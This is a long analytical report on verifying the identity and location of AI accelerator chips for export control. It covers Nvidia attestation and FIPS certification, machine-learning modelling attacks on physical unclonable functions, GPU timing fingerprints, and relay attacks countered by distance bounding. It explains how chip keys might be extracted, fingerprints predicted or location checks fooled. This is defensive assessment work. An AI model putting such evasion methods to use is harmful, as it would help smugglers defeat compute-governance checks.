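The white paper does not define what counts as a sophisticated attack. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the GPU's package to probe the connections inside. They consider this highly impractical because a modern GPU has many densely connected layers and an attacker would probably destroy the chip. Nvidia's design relies on the same assumption and does not encrypt the memory inside the package.

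The assumption is fairly safe for bulk smuggling, because smugglers need their GPUs to keep working. It is less safe against a state or an operator with a laboratory, who could sacrifice a few chips to look for a cheaper attack.

The methods that have done the most damage since 2019 fall between reading the outside wires and opening the package. They include measuring a chip's timing and radio emissions and disturbing its voltage. The white paper doesn't specify whether a voltage glitch counts as basic or sophisticated. Its discussion of side channels mainly covers the server's remote-management controller and the GPU's performance counters, which Nvidia restricts or switches off in confidential mode. Nvidia says it added countermeasures against induced faults in the generations before Hopper, but this doesn't show how much harder they make an attack. An assessor should ask Nvidia for test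 results on glitches and emissions, and for the cost of repeating any successful attack on another chip.

The white paper also lists denial of service among its exclusions, such as an operator cutting the renter's network access or disconnecting the GPU's power. A renter would notice and could stop paying. In export control, however, the owner may want the chip to stop responding, so this exclusion leaves out the easiest way to avoid a check.

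Nvidia's advertising is less careful than its white paper. On its attestation page, Nvidia promises to "Establish Absolute Trust in Your GPU Infrastructure". Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes Nvidia as claiming that its technology protects against cloud providers "or anyone with physical access to the servers". If the technology works as intended, it does protect against a technician who attaches a device to the wires, but in the white paper Nvidia doesn't promise protection against attacks in a laboratory. Where the advertising and the white paper conflict, an assessor should go by the white paper.

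In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers recovered attestation keys from their main processors. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that this also broke the attestation of Nvidia GPUs, because the GPU's confidential mode relies on the processor. AMD and Intel, which make the processors, consider such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company therefore plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says that the findings do not change its position.

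These replies are defensible if the servers are in a guarded building and the operator has a reputation to lose. But they give no assurance if the operator is the suspect, because both companies have already said they do not promise to resist attacks by the operator.

Fleet Intelligence attests GPUs in ordinary mode, without a confidential virtual machine, so the 2025 result does not directly defeat it. But ordinary mode gives the owner full control of the operating system and of every message between the GPU and Nvidia. The official therefore depends on the GPU's own root of trust, with no protected software on the server.

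### What the H100's certificate covers

Nvidia has also had the H100 independently tested against FIPS 140-3, the standard that the US government requires for products that protect its sensitive data with cryptography. NIST, the US standards agency that publishes it, lists test areas including firmware, key management, physical security, and "non-invasive" attacks such as measuring power consumption.

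The standard has four levels, each including the requirements of those below it. The table draws on the summaries in Corsec's *FIPS 140-3* and SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, and on the older version of the standard, NIST's *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules*, which has the same four levels.

| Level | What it adds for physical security | What an owner would face |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | No special obstacle |
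| 2 | Tamper evidence, such as a coating or seal that shows damage | Traces that an inspector could find later |
| 3 | Tamper resistance, such as a strong enclosure that erases secrets when somebody opens its cover | A risk of losing the key while trying to reach it |
| 4 | Detection of intrusion from any direction, followed by immediate erasure | Protection meant for places with no other physical security |

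The H100 passed FIPS 140 validation at Level 2 and has certificate number 5446, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, a consultancy that worked with Nvidia on the validation. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* shows that the H100 had been on the official list of products under test since 22 February 2024.

The certificate is evidence that the H100 uses approved cryptography correctly, restricts functions according to the user's role, and shows signs of damage if opened. Those signs are useful to a buyer who examines a chip on receipt, but of little use to an official in Washington unless an inspector examines chip 4711 in person. Level 2 does not require the chip to resist being opened or to erase its key. Level 4 is the closest match for a device held by its adversary, but a GPU would probably need a sealed enclosure and its own battery to reach it.

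The overall level can differ from the level in a particular area tested. According to the list in atsec's *Cryptographic Testing*, a key store built into Apple's processors received Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security in June 2026. An assessor should therefore check the physical-security rating on certificate 5446 and read its security policy, which specifies which part of the GPU the laboratory tested and with which firmware.

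A certificate for the H100 is not evidence about the H200 or the Blackwell GPUs. Nvidia has submitted a security module from Vera, the processor that accompanies its Rubin GPUs. The module entered official review on 16 September 2026, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*. Even a new certificate would not rule out flaws, since the Infineon chips that produced weak RSA keys had passed under the previous version of the standard.

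### What AMD, Google and Intel publish

Nvidia has documented its accelerators' identity more fully than its main competitors have. AMD has published a good deal about attestation in its Epyc processors but apparently much less about its accelerators. In a comparison of the two companies' newest server racks, VentureBeat reports that Nvidia builds confidential computing into every component of Rubin, while AMD's Helios emphasises open standards for connecting chips. Open connections do not show a verifier which chip is at the other end. AMD helped to found the Caliptra project, so an assessor should ask which of its accelerators contain Caliptra and how AMD certifies their keys.

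*Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a survey by elsiejang1 from some time after November 2025, reports that Google's accelerators, called TPUs, did not yet support confidential computing. TPUs may still have identity keys that Google uses internally. Google has mostly kept TPUs in its own data centres and rented them out, so it could keep track of them without outside help.

Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that customers gain some protection when the chipmaker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two are less likely to collude. If Google makes a chip, certifies its key and also operates it, an outside verifier has only Google's word about both the key and the chip's operation. This hardly matters for smuggling, but it would matter a great deal to a treaty partner.

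Intel runs an attestation service that covers Nvidia's H100 and B200. Intel checks the server's processor itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service and includes the result in its own response. If Nvidia's service is unavailable, Intel's returns an error. A government that used Intel's service to check these GPUs would therefore still depend on Nvidia. Intel also makes its own accelerators, called Gaudi, but has said far less about how a remote verifier could identify one.

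Some accelerators can take part in confidential computing without an identity of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes accelerators with built-in support from those that connect to the outside through a protected part of the server's processor. The second arrangement may satisfy a renter, but it proves the identity of the processor, and an owner could move the accelerator to another server. A rule that covers several makers' chips should therefore require a key in the accelerator itself, because otherwise smugglers will have a reason to prefer the accelerators with the weakest identity.

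### A renter's protection in a regulator's hands

Confidential computing lets a renter use a machine without trusting whoever runs it. Nvidia treats the operating system, the cloud provider and the software that divides a server between customers as untrusted. Export control also needs protection against a hostile owner, but a different kind from the one a renter wants.

A renter wants to keep data secret while a job runs, which may take hours or weeks. Any genuine GPU with sound firmware will do, and the renter usually does not care which GPU it is or which building it is in. An export-control official has no data on the chip to protect, but needs to know which chip it is and where it is, and has to keep checking both for years.

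The operator's motives differ too. A cloud company that spied on a customer would risk its whole business for one customer's data, and it would have to attack the particular server that customer was using. The owner of a smuggled chip has no customers to lose. It can take its time, extract a key from whichever chip is easiest to attack, and use that key to hide its own chips. Leaving laboratory attacks out of scope therefore matters little to the renter, but it removes the main protection the official wanted.

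The renter can also act on a failed attestation without anyone's help, by not sending the data. The Trusted Computing Group considers this step essential, because a verifier must have something to grant or withhold, and one that only files the results "in a place nobody checks" has no effect on security. An official who receives a failed attestation from chip 4711 in Kuala Lumpur has nothing to withhold from it, and the chip will keep training models.

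Nvidia could refuse to supply more chips, replacement parts and technical support to any company whose registered GPUs repeatedly failed the check or stopped responding. That would put real pressure on a neocloud that expects to buy from Nvidia every year, but very little on a front company like the ones in the smuggling cases, which can place one large order, pass every check until the servers arrive, and then disappear.

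## Considering physical fingerprints in place of stored keys

Nvidia does not promise that an accelerator's identity key will withstand a laboratory attack, so some researchers want to identify a chip by its physical differences from other chips instead. One way is to give it a physically unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose output depends on random variations in manufacturing.

*Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) defines a physical unclonable function (PUF) as a partly disordered physical system that gives a response *R* = F(*C*) to each challenge *C*. Every chip has its own function F, which depends on nanometre-scale disorder that nobody, including the maker, should be able to reproduce.

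### Telling chips apart by their output

A good fingerprint differs between chips but stays the same in any one chip. *CPU-Auth* (2026), a proposal for recognising processors, uses the names uniqueness and stability for these two properties. If the output is a string of bits, engineers can measure both by counting the bits that differ between two readings. Here is an invented example with 16 bits:

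| Reading | Output | Bits that differ from chip A's first reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chip A, first reading | 1011 0010 0110 1001 | – |
| Chip A, later reading | 1011 0010 0111 1001 | 1 of 16 (6%) |
| Chip B | 0001 0100 1111 1100 | 8 of 16 (50%) |

Readings from two different chips should ideally differ in half their bits. Repeated readings of one chip should ideally be identical, but temperature, voltage and electrical noise always flip a few bits, so the verifier has to set a limit between these extremes on how many differences it accepts. If it accepts up to 4 differences in 16 bits, the genuine chip passes easily, but so would about 4% of all other chips. With 256 bits and the same proportional limit of 64 differences, fewer than one in 10¹⁵ other chips would pass. These figures assume that the bits are independent, which may not be true in a real chip.

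### Regenerating one key from memory cells

A weak PUF has very few challenges, often only one. The chip keeps the response internal and uses it as a secret key. "Weak" refers to the small number of challenges, not to the design's security.

The most common weak PUF uses SRAM, a type of memory found in nearly all digital chips. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues explain how it works in *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions*. Each SRAM cell stores one bit in two small circuits connected in a loop. When the power comes on, the loop settles at 0 or 1, and tiny differences between its transistors usually push it to the same value each time. The start-up values of a few thousand cells therefore form a fingerprint, and the maker needs to add hardly any circuitry. NXP and Microsemi announced products with SRAM PUFs in early 2013.

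A key with one wrong bit is useless, so the chip has to correct the cells that settle the wrong way. To make this possible, the maker stores helper data when it first measures the chip. In a simple version, five cells protect one bit of the key. Suppose the cells start up as 10011 and the key bit is 1. The maker repeats the key bit five times to get 11111, and the helper data marks the positions where the two strings differ, 01100. Later the cells start up as 10111, with one error. The chip flips the marked positions and gets 11011. Most of these bits are 1, so the chip correctly recovers the key bit as 1. Someone who reads the helper data does not learn the key bit, as long as the cells are equally likely to start at 0 or 1.

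This simple code would fail too often in practice. If each cell is wrong 6% of the time, as in the example above, the majority of a group of five is wrong about 0.2% of the time. A 128-bit key has 128 such groups, so about a quarter of all start-ups would produce a wrong key. Designers therefore use stronger codes or choose better cells. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) chooses better cells for a small sensor. It measures the cells repeatedly at different temperatures and voltages and keeps only the most stable ones, so a code that corrects a single flipped bit is enough. The age of the chip also affects stability.

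After the correction, the chip hashes the result. *DUFT* (2026), another design for small devices, explains that cells may lean towards 0 or 1 and neighbouring cells may resemble each other, but the hash hides these patterns. Engineers call the combination of error correction and hashing a fuzzy extractor.

A weak PUF changes only where the key comes from. An attacker who opens an unpowered chip no longer finds a key in its fuses. The factory has no secret to write into the chip, though it still has to certify the chip's public key. But once the chip has regenerated the key, it signs challenges in the usual way, so attacks that measure a working chip, disturb its voltage or exploit its firmware may still extract the key.

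### Answering a different challenge every time

A strong PUF can respond to an enormous number of challenges and normally sends its responses outside the chip. The verifier records some responses before the chip is sold and later checks whether the chip still gives the same ones. Rührmair and colleagues require that nobody be able to build a physical copy, read out all the responses in days or weeks even with free access to the chip, or predict the response to a new challenge after seeing many others.

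The standard example is the arbiter PUF. Two electrical signals start together and race through *k* stages. In each stage, one bit of the challenge determines whether the signals go straight on or swap paths. At the end, a circuit called an arbiter outputs 1 or 0 depending on which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ challenges, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Trying all of them at a million a second would take more than half a million years.

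The trouble is that a short formula describes the race. Let *D*ᵢ be the upper signal's lead after stage *i*. Let *s*ᵢ be +1 if the signals go straight through that stage and −1 if they swap, since swapping turns a lead into a lag. Then

*D*ᵢ = *s*ᵢ*D*ᵢ₋₁ + *d*ᵢ,

where *d*ᵢ is the small lead that the stage itself adds, which has one value for the straight setting and another for the swapped one. Working through all the stages gives the final lead:

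Δ = *w*₁Φ₁ + *w*₂Φ₂ + … + *w*ₖΦₖ + *w*ₖ₊₁, with Φᵢ = *s*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ₊₁ × … × *s*ₖ.

The output is 1 if Δ is positive and 0 if it is negative. The weights *w* combine the stage delays and differ from chip to chip. The values Φ depend only on the challenge, so anyone can calculate them.

In a PUF with two stages and weights of 3, −5 and 1 picoseconds, if both stages go straight, Δ = 3 − 5 + 1 = −1 and the output is 0. If only the second stage swaps, Φ₁ and Φ₂ are both −1, so Δ = −3 + 5 + 1 = 3 and the output is 1. A 64-stage PUF works the same way, and its 65 weights determine its response to all 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible challenges.

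### How "unclonable" fared

Each response shows whether a known combination of the weights is positive or negative. Given enough responses, a computer can estimate the weights and predict the remaining responses. Researchers call this a modelling attack. Rührmair and colleagues carried it out on simulated PUFs using standard machine-learning methods. For the basic arbiter PUF, they needed one core of a PC that cost less than €1,000.

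They found that the number of responses an attacker needs is roughly

*N* ≈ 0.5 × (*k* + 1)/ε,

where ε is the share of wrong predictions that the attacker will tolerate. For 64 stages and 5% errors, this gives 650 responses, and the experiment took 640. Going from 64 to 128 stages squares the number of possible challenges but only doubles the number of responses the attacker has to see.

A genuine arbiter PUF changed almost 5% of its responses when the temperature changed by 45 °C. A verifier has to tolerate that many errors from the genuine chip, so it would also accept a model that predicts the chip's responses with 95% accuracy.

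Designers had already tried to make the formula more complicated. An XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs and outputs only whether the number of ones among their outputs is odd or even. A feed-forward PUF uses the state of the race at early stages to set some later stages. Both designs slowed the attack, but Rührmair and colleagues still succeeded against PUFs up to a certain size.

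Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues (2013) repeated the work on real chips in *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*. They collected 200,000 responses from each of ten PUFs on reprogrammable chips and ten on custom-made ones, and the results were close to those of the simulations. *Machine learning attacks on 65nm Arbiter PUFs* reports that a model of another real 64-stage PUF was 90% accurate after only 500 responses.

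| Target | Responses observed | Computing time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages, simulated | 640 | 0.01 seconds | 95% |
| The same | 18,050 | 0.6 seconds | 99.9% |
| Arbiter PUF, 64 stages, real chips | 6,500 | Under a second | 99% |
| XOR of five arbiter PUFs, 64 stages, real chips | 78,000 | 18 to 39 minutes | 99% |
| XOR of six arbiter PUFs, 64 stages, simulated | 200,000 | 31 hours | 99% |
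| Feed-forward PUF with eight loops, 64 stages, simulated | 50,000 | 47 minutes a trial | 99.5% in the best of 40 trials |

Going by the table, combining more arbiter PUFs would be a defence, but each extra one also makes the genuine device less reliable. If each arbiter PUF gives a wrong response 5% of the time, the XOR of six is wrong about 23% of the time.

A 2015 attack still defeated this defence by using an additional clue. If a PUF's answer to a repeated challenge changes, the race must have been close. With this information, the number of responses the attack needed grew only in proportion to the number of arbiter PUFs. In a simulation, two million responses were enough to model an XOR of 32 arbiter PUFs.

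The same research included an attack on a commercial product. An RFID company was offering tags with a built-in PUF, at a few cents each in bulk, to protect medicines and luxury goods and for access control and payment. Each tag used one 64-stage arbiter PUF four times and combined the results. An attacker had to hold a reader within about five centimetres of the tag for less than 200 milliseconds, long enough for four exchanges containing 1,024 response bits. A laptop then needed about 40 seconds to build a model. The model was 85.8% accurate, while the tags were consistent only 87.5% of the time. When loaded onto a programmable card costing less than $25, the model passed as genuine in the seller's own test software. The attack succeeded on all ten tags tried.

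The makers had also given up unclonability in their design. They stored the PUF's weights on the tag in encrypted form so that a reader could check the tag offline. Any reader with the decryption key could therefore calculate the correct responses and impersonate the tag.

Modelling attacks do not work on SRAM PUFs, because a PUF with a single secret response gives an attacker no data to train a model on. But a laboratory can copy the response. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013), in *Cloning Physically Unclonable Functions*, used a focused ion beam machine to alter a second chip until it gave the same response as the original. Their target was their own proof-of-concept design, not a commercial product. An attacker who only wants to fool a remote verifier would not need a second chip, since a program with the key can produce valid signatures.

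Vendors often present PUFs as tamper-evident, meaning that opening the chip should change the fingerprint and destroy the key. Helfmeier and colleagues found that this was "generally assumed and seldom verified". Researchers had removed up to 99% of a chip's thickness without changing its SRAM response, and had used a laser to read the start-up values from a microcontroller. An attacker could also take the key from the register where the chip puts it. Helfmeier and colleagues concluded that a PUF adds only a layer of obfuscation against someone willing to open the chip.

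It is hard to make a fingerprint that reveals tampering, because manufacturers want one that survives heat, cold and years of use, and such a fingerprint tends to survive tampering too. A coating PUF avoids this conflict by measuring a protective layer over the chip, so that damage to the layer changes the key. The laser experiment was on a chip with 180-nanometre features, far coarser than those of a modern accelerator, and the same work would be harder on an H200. Even so, a maker who says that an accelerator's PUF is tamper-evident should be able to show what happened to the key when a laboratory opened one of the chips.

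### What PUF designers tried next

One remedy is a controlled PUF, which hashes its responses before sending them out so that the attacker no longer sees which signal won each race. Rührmair and colleagues agreed that this stops modelling attacks unless the attacker can tap the signals inside the chip. However, a hash changes completely if one bit of the response is wrong, so the chip has to correct errors before hashing. That requires helper data, and by 2015 researchers had shown that an attacker could use this data to build a model of the PUF.

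Other designers kept looking for a circuit too complicated for machine learning to model. *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* (Fei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Attackers modelled the Interpose PUF in 2020, two years after it came out, and a 2020 feed-forward design in 2024. Several designs had passed standard randomness tests shortly before attackers modelled them, so these tests are poor evidence of security. A new design may also look strong only because nobody has yet adapted an attack to it.

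Fei and colleagues try to replace this trial and error with a calculation. They consider all the PUFs of a given design that could have produced the responses an attacker has seen, and estimate how well those responses predict the next one. The result does not depend on any particular learning method. They apply the calculation to the Configurable Tristate PUF, a recent design that switches between several circuits according to the challenge and that nobody is known to have broken. This improves on waiting for attackers, but it only covers an attacker who learns from challenges and responses. The 2015 attack also used how consistently the PUF repeated its responses.

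An accelerator maker can mostly ignore this contest. Strong PUFs appeal to makers of devices too small and cheap for ordinary cryptography, but an accelerator has plenty of room for a signature circuit. If its maker wants a PUF, the sensible choice is a weak one that supplies the key for a standard signature.

### Fingerprints that GPUs already have

A GPU contains many copies of the same processing unit, and these copies differ slightly in speed. Software can measure the differences, so a GPU may have a usable fingerprint even if its maker never planned one.

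In *DRAWNAPART*, Laor, Mehanna and colleagues (2022) showed that an ordinary web page could do this. They worried that a website might use the fingerprint to track people who had deleted their cookies. Their script timed the GPU on a series of drawing tasks, each of which kept particular units busy. They compared the idea to an arbiter PUF. Among ten identical PCs with Nvidia GTX 1650 graphics cards, the script picked the right one 95.8% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Among 23 PCs with an older Intel graphics processor, its best result was 63.7%. When they swapped the processors of two PCs, the fingerprint moved with the processor.

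A further test covered 21 of the Intel PCs over 24 days. Accuracy stayed better than chance but was lower than in the main test, perhaps because the browser kept restarting. In one of the two browsers, it also declined slightly. That is good enough for a website that wants to track most of its visitors, but an export official needs a fingerprint that lasts for years.

Data-centre GPUs give clearer results because the tester can run any program on them. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measures how long each processing unit in two L40 data-centre GPUs takes to fetch data from memory that the units share. The two GPUs had almost the same average, about 278 clock cycles, but the pattern across the units differed enough for a program to always tell them apart. Part of the pattern comes from which two of the 144 units Nvidia switches off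 in each L40. There are only 10,296 possible pairs, so this part alone could not distinguish 100,000 chips.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes similar maps of rented GPUs, made so that customers can check whether a cloud company has swapped their machine. One map hardly changed during six hours at full load. The program also told two GPUs apart without error, but these were different products, so the result is little evidence about whether it can distinguish identical ones. Alpay and Alpay offer the method for cooperative hosts and note that an uncooperative host can refuse to run the test.

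An assessor should check whether a proposed fingerprint identifies an individual chip or only its model. The fingerprint in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) depends on small rounding differences in a GPU's arithmetic. It is the same for every GPU of a given model, so it could reveal that an H200 had been replaced with a cheaper model, but not that it had been replaced with another H200.

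### Tee and Happel's proposal

*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes that location checks use a fingerprint instead of the chip's key, so that a smuggler has no key to extract.

The scheme registers each chip before it is sold. The maker or a regulator chooses a set of random numbers, called seeds, and runs a fingerprinting program on the chip with each one. Every seed produces a different fingerprint, and a server stores the results. To verify the chip later, the server sends it one of these seeds that it has not sent before. The chip runs the program with that seed and returns the fingerprint. The server checks that the fingerprint matches the stored one and arrived in time.

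The seeds prevent replay, as fresh challenges do in a signature scheme. Each seed must therefore be new, and the owner must not be able to guess it. The memory maps that Alpay and Alpay measure do not depend on a seed, so by this standard they are not enough against a hostile owner.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race, somewhat like the two signals in an arbiter PUF. One thread in each unit reads a shared counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows its place in the queue, which depends partly on small physical differences between the units. The program repeats the race many times, and the seed determines which threads take part and how long each one waits before it starts. The fingerprint is the list of all the numbers read, and the distance between two fingerprints *x* and *y* is the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, |*x*₁ − *y*₁| + |*x*₂ − *y*₂|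 + … .

Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 H200s rented from a cloud marketplace. They ran it ten times on every GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Each run took about 2.9 seconds. For each GPU and seed, they treated eight runs as the registration and the other two as later checks. They then matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint.

| Method | Correct GPU identified | 95% confidence interval |
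|---|---|---|
| One run per check | 98.8% | 97.3% to 99.5% |
| Two runs per check, using the better match | 100% | 98.5% to 100% |

In a separate test with 8 GPUs and 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints. The method did not need machine learning, so anyone can see why the server accepted or rejected a match.

The scheme could fill a gap in Nvidia's own tools. Fleet Intelligence cannot attest an H200 in ordinary mode, whereas Tee and Happel's software ran on unmodified rented H200s. But nobody registered the H200s Nvidia has already sold. Officials would have to register them at their owners' sites, and would need some other evidence of which chip they were registering.

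Tee and Happel want tests on more GPUs and more seeds, and expect a larger population to require more runs at both registration and verification. They have not established whether the fingerprints survive transport, power cycles, temperature changes or years of use. If the fingerprints drift, it may be possible to correct for this or to register each chip under several conditions.

The hardest question is whether the owner could calculate the right fingerprint in time without the chip, which would defeat the scheme. Tee and Happel have not shown that this is impossible. They call for repeated attempts to break the program, preferably with Nvidia's help, since outsiders do not know in detail how its chips work. They also suggest developing many fingerprinting programs, so that an owner who had defeated the known ones could not be sure which program the next check would use.

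The history of the arbiter PUF is a reason for caution about the GPU race. In both schemes, the chip answers many challenges, its responses leave the chip, and the owner can query it freely. The GPU race may be far harder to model because it involves more than a hundred units and a complicated memory system. But complexity also protected the XOR and Interpose PUFs until someone found the right method. An assessor should give the scheme little weight against a skilled opponent until independent teams have tried to break it and published their results.

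Registration also takes a lot of GPU time. If officials check every chip once a day for five years, they need 1,825 seeds per chip. With eight runs per seed, as in the test, registration takes almost 12 hours per chip, or about 134 years of GPU time for 100,000 chips. Weekly checks would reduce this to less than two hours per chip.

The other drawback is that the server has to keep its fingerprints secret, because anyone who obtained them could answer the remaining checks. The scheme therefore still depends on a central list of secrets, like the ones that intelligence agencies reportedly sought from SIM card makers.

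### From 24 chips to 100,000

A method that scored 100% on 24 chips could still make many mistakes in a national scheme. The confidence interval goes down to 98.5%, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, officials checking 100,000 chips would get 1,500 wrong results in every round. If they rechecked those chips and the errors were random, only about 23 would fail twice. But if certain chips fail because they have aged or run hot, most would fail again.

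The confidence interval also applies only to a search among 24 chips. Suppose any particular wrong chip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching a fingerprint better than the right chip does. In a search among 24 chips, the server would make a mistake about 0.2% of the time, and a test with 240 pairs of runs would more likely than not show no mistakes. In a search among 100,000 chips, an average of ten wrong chips would match better than the right one, so the server would almost never identify the right chip.

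An official who already expects chip 4711 can avoid this search by comparing the answer only with chip 4711's record. The official then has to decide how far apart two fingerprints can be and still count as a match. If the limit is too strict, genuine chips fail, and if it is too loose, other chips pass. Tee and Happel found that fingerprints from the same GPU were usually close together but occasionally varied a lot. They did not report how often chips would wrongly pass or fail at a given limit, which an official would need to know.

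A larger test would not use much computing time. By a common rule of thumb, showing that the error rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 pairs of runs without a mistake. At 2.9 seconds a run, that comes to 20 days on one GPU. But the runs would have to be spread over thousands of GPUs, which Nvidia or a large cloud company could provide much more easily than two researchers renting them.

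Until someone runs such a test, a fingerprint would be more useful alongside a signature than in place of one. A smuggler who had copied chip 4711's key would then also have to produce the chip's fingerprint. Officials could treat a mismatch as a reason to send an inspector, which would make occasional false alarms tolerable.

### The time a fingerprint takes

To judge distance from a timed reply, the verifier must separate the network's delay from the chip's. A signature takes very little time to calculate, but the fingerprint takes 2.9 seconds. If that running time varies by 1%, the verifier is uncertain by 29 milliseconds. In that time a signal in optical fibre can travel 5,800 kilometres, enough for a round trip to a place 2,900 kilometres away, which is farther than Shenzhen is from Kuala Lumpur.

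Tee and Happel recognise this problem. They add that even if the running time were steady, an owner who could make the program run faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, could use the time saved to hide the extra time signals take to travel to and from a more distant chip. To locate a chip to within 100 kilometres, the verifier would have to know the fastest possible running time to within one millisecond, or one part in 2,900. They have not published how much the running time varied between their 24 GPUs, or how much faster a determined owner could make it.

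## Tying the identity to a place and to a working machine

An owner who cannot extract chip 4711's key or predict its fingerprint can still relay the official's challenges from Kuala Lumpur to the real chip in Shenzhen. Researchers have used relays against bank cards and car keys. The main defence is to time the reply.

### Genuine devices answering from somewhere else

The chip in a bank card proves that the card is genuine, but it doesn't show the cardholder which payment the card is approving. Saar Drimer and Steven Murdoch of the University of Cambridge exploited this in *Keep Your Enemies Close* (2007). In their example, a diner puts her card into a restaurant's rigged terminal to pay for lunch while an accomplice at a jeweller's puts a fake card into a normal terminal to buy a diamond. The fake card holds no key. It relays challenges from the jeweller's terminal to the diner's card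 by radio and returns the responses, so the diner pays for the diamond. Drimer and Murdoch built the equipment and showed that it worked on Britain's live card system.

The designers of keyless cars made a similar mistake. These cars unlock when the key answers a challenge, on the assumption that only a nearby key can answer. In *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars* (2011), Aurélien Francillon, Boris Danev and Srdjan Čapkun tested ten models from eight manufacturers. Their relay worked with the key up to 50 metres from the car. The manufacturer's choice of encryption made no difference, because the relay only carried the radio signals back and forth.

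Bryan Parno described the computer version in *Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (2008). Suppose somebody uses a TPM to check whether the computer in front of them is free of malicious software. Any malicious software on that computer can forward the challenge to a clean computer elsewhere, whose genuine TPM signs a truthful report about its own machine. The certificate shows that a genuine TPM answered, but not which computer that TPM is in. Parno's suggested remedies included a code on the computer's case that identifies its TPM, and a special port that connects directly to the TPM.

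Like Parno's code for a TPM, a registry of public keys lets an official look up which key an AI chip should use to answer. But an official in Washington can't plug a cable into a machine in Kuala Lumpur, so they have to infer from the timing of the chip's reply whether it is nearby.

### Distance bounding

Stefan Brands and David Chaum proposed the timing defence in *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993). Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, a billionth of a second, and no signal is faster. A device that replies within a few nanoseconds must therefore be close. But calculating a signature takes much longer, so an attacker with a faster device could use the time saved to hide a relay's delay.

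Brands and Chaum therefore separated the timed exchange from the signature. The device first chooses secret random bits and commits to them by sending a scrambled version, which stops it from changing them later. The verifier then sends random bits one at a time and times each reply. The device combines each bit it receives with its next secret bit, using an operation so simple that it takes almost no time, and returns the result. Afterwards the device reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange.

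To reply sooner than the real device, an attacker standing closer to the verifier must guess each bit, with a one in two chance of being right. The chance of guessing all 20 bits correctly in a 20-bit exchange is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million.

Drimer and Murdoch built a version of this timing check for bank cards that needed only modest changes to existing hardware. Mastercard's contactless specification now includes an optional timed exchange, and NXP offers a similar check in its newer MIFARE cards. Some recent cars time the key's reply over ultra-wideband radio, which uses very short pulses. This can still fail if the receiver gets a pulse's arrival time wrong. In *Ghost Peak*, Patrick Leu and colleagues (2022) used a $65 device to make two Apple chips 12 metres apart measure their distance as zero in up to 4% of attempts.

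A car has to detect whether its key is one metre away or fifty, but a location scheme for AI chips only has to distinguish Malaysia from China. It can therefore tolerate errors of hundreds of kilometres and work over the ordinary internet.

### From a timed reply to a circle on the map

Suppose an official's server in Singapore sends chip 4711 a challenge. Let *d* be the distance to the chip, *v* the speed of the signal, *T* the time until the reply arrives, and *p* the time the chip spends calculating it. The signal has to cover the distance twice, so *T* is at least 2*d*/*v* + *p*. Rearranging gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be:

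*d* ≤ *v*(*T* − *p*)/2.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds and the official assumes that the calculation took no time, the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.006/2 = 600 kilometres from the server. Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometres from the server in Singapore and Shenzhen is about 2,600, so a reply from Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds. The official can rule out Shenzhen but cannot conclude that the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, because Singapore and a large part of Sumatra are also within 600 kilometres of the server.

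Allowing for the time the chip takes to sign makes the circle smaller. If the chip needs at least 1 millisecond, the limit falls to 500 kilometres. The official must use the shortest time in which the owner could get a signature out of the chip, because an overestimate could make the circle too small to include the chip's true position. Assuming that signing takes no time always avoids this error.

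IAPS has since published an outline of how such a scheme could run in practice. Applied to chip 4711, its seven steps are:

1. The verifier rents landmarks, which are trusted servers in known places, and puts more of them near the borders of restricted countries.
2. The landmarks time messages to each other. The verifier knows how far apart they are, so it can estimate how far away a chip might be when its reply takes a given time.
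3. The owner adjusts its firewall to let the landmarks' messages through.
4. The chip connects to a landmark and proves its identity with its key and certificate.
5. Several landmarks each time a series of pings, typically 20, and keep the fastest result.
6. Each landmark converts its result into a maximum distance, which gives a circle on the map. The chip should be where the circles overlap.
7. The verifier repeats the check over hours or days and flags the chip only if the suspicious results persist.

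The landmarks keep the fastest reply because traffic on the network can add time but never remove it.

The closer the nearest forbidden place is, the faster a reply has to be. The last column uses the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 kilometres a second, because the owner might have a radio or satellite link that is faster than fibre. IAPS gives the distances for Seoul and Gdansk.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Slowest acceptable reply, fibre | Slowest acceptable reply, any signal |
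|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
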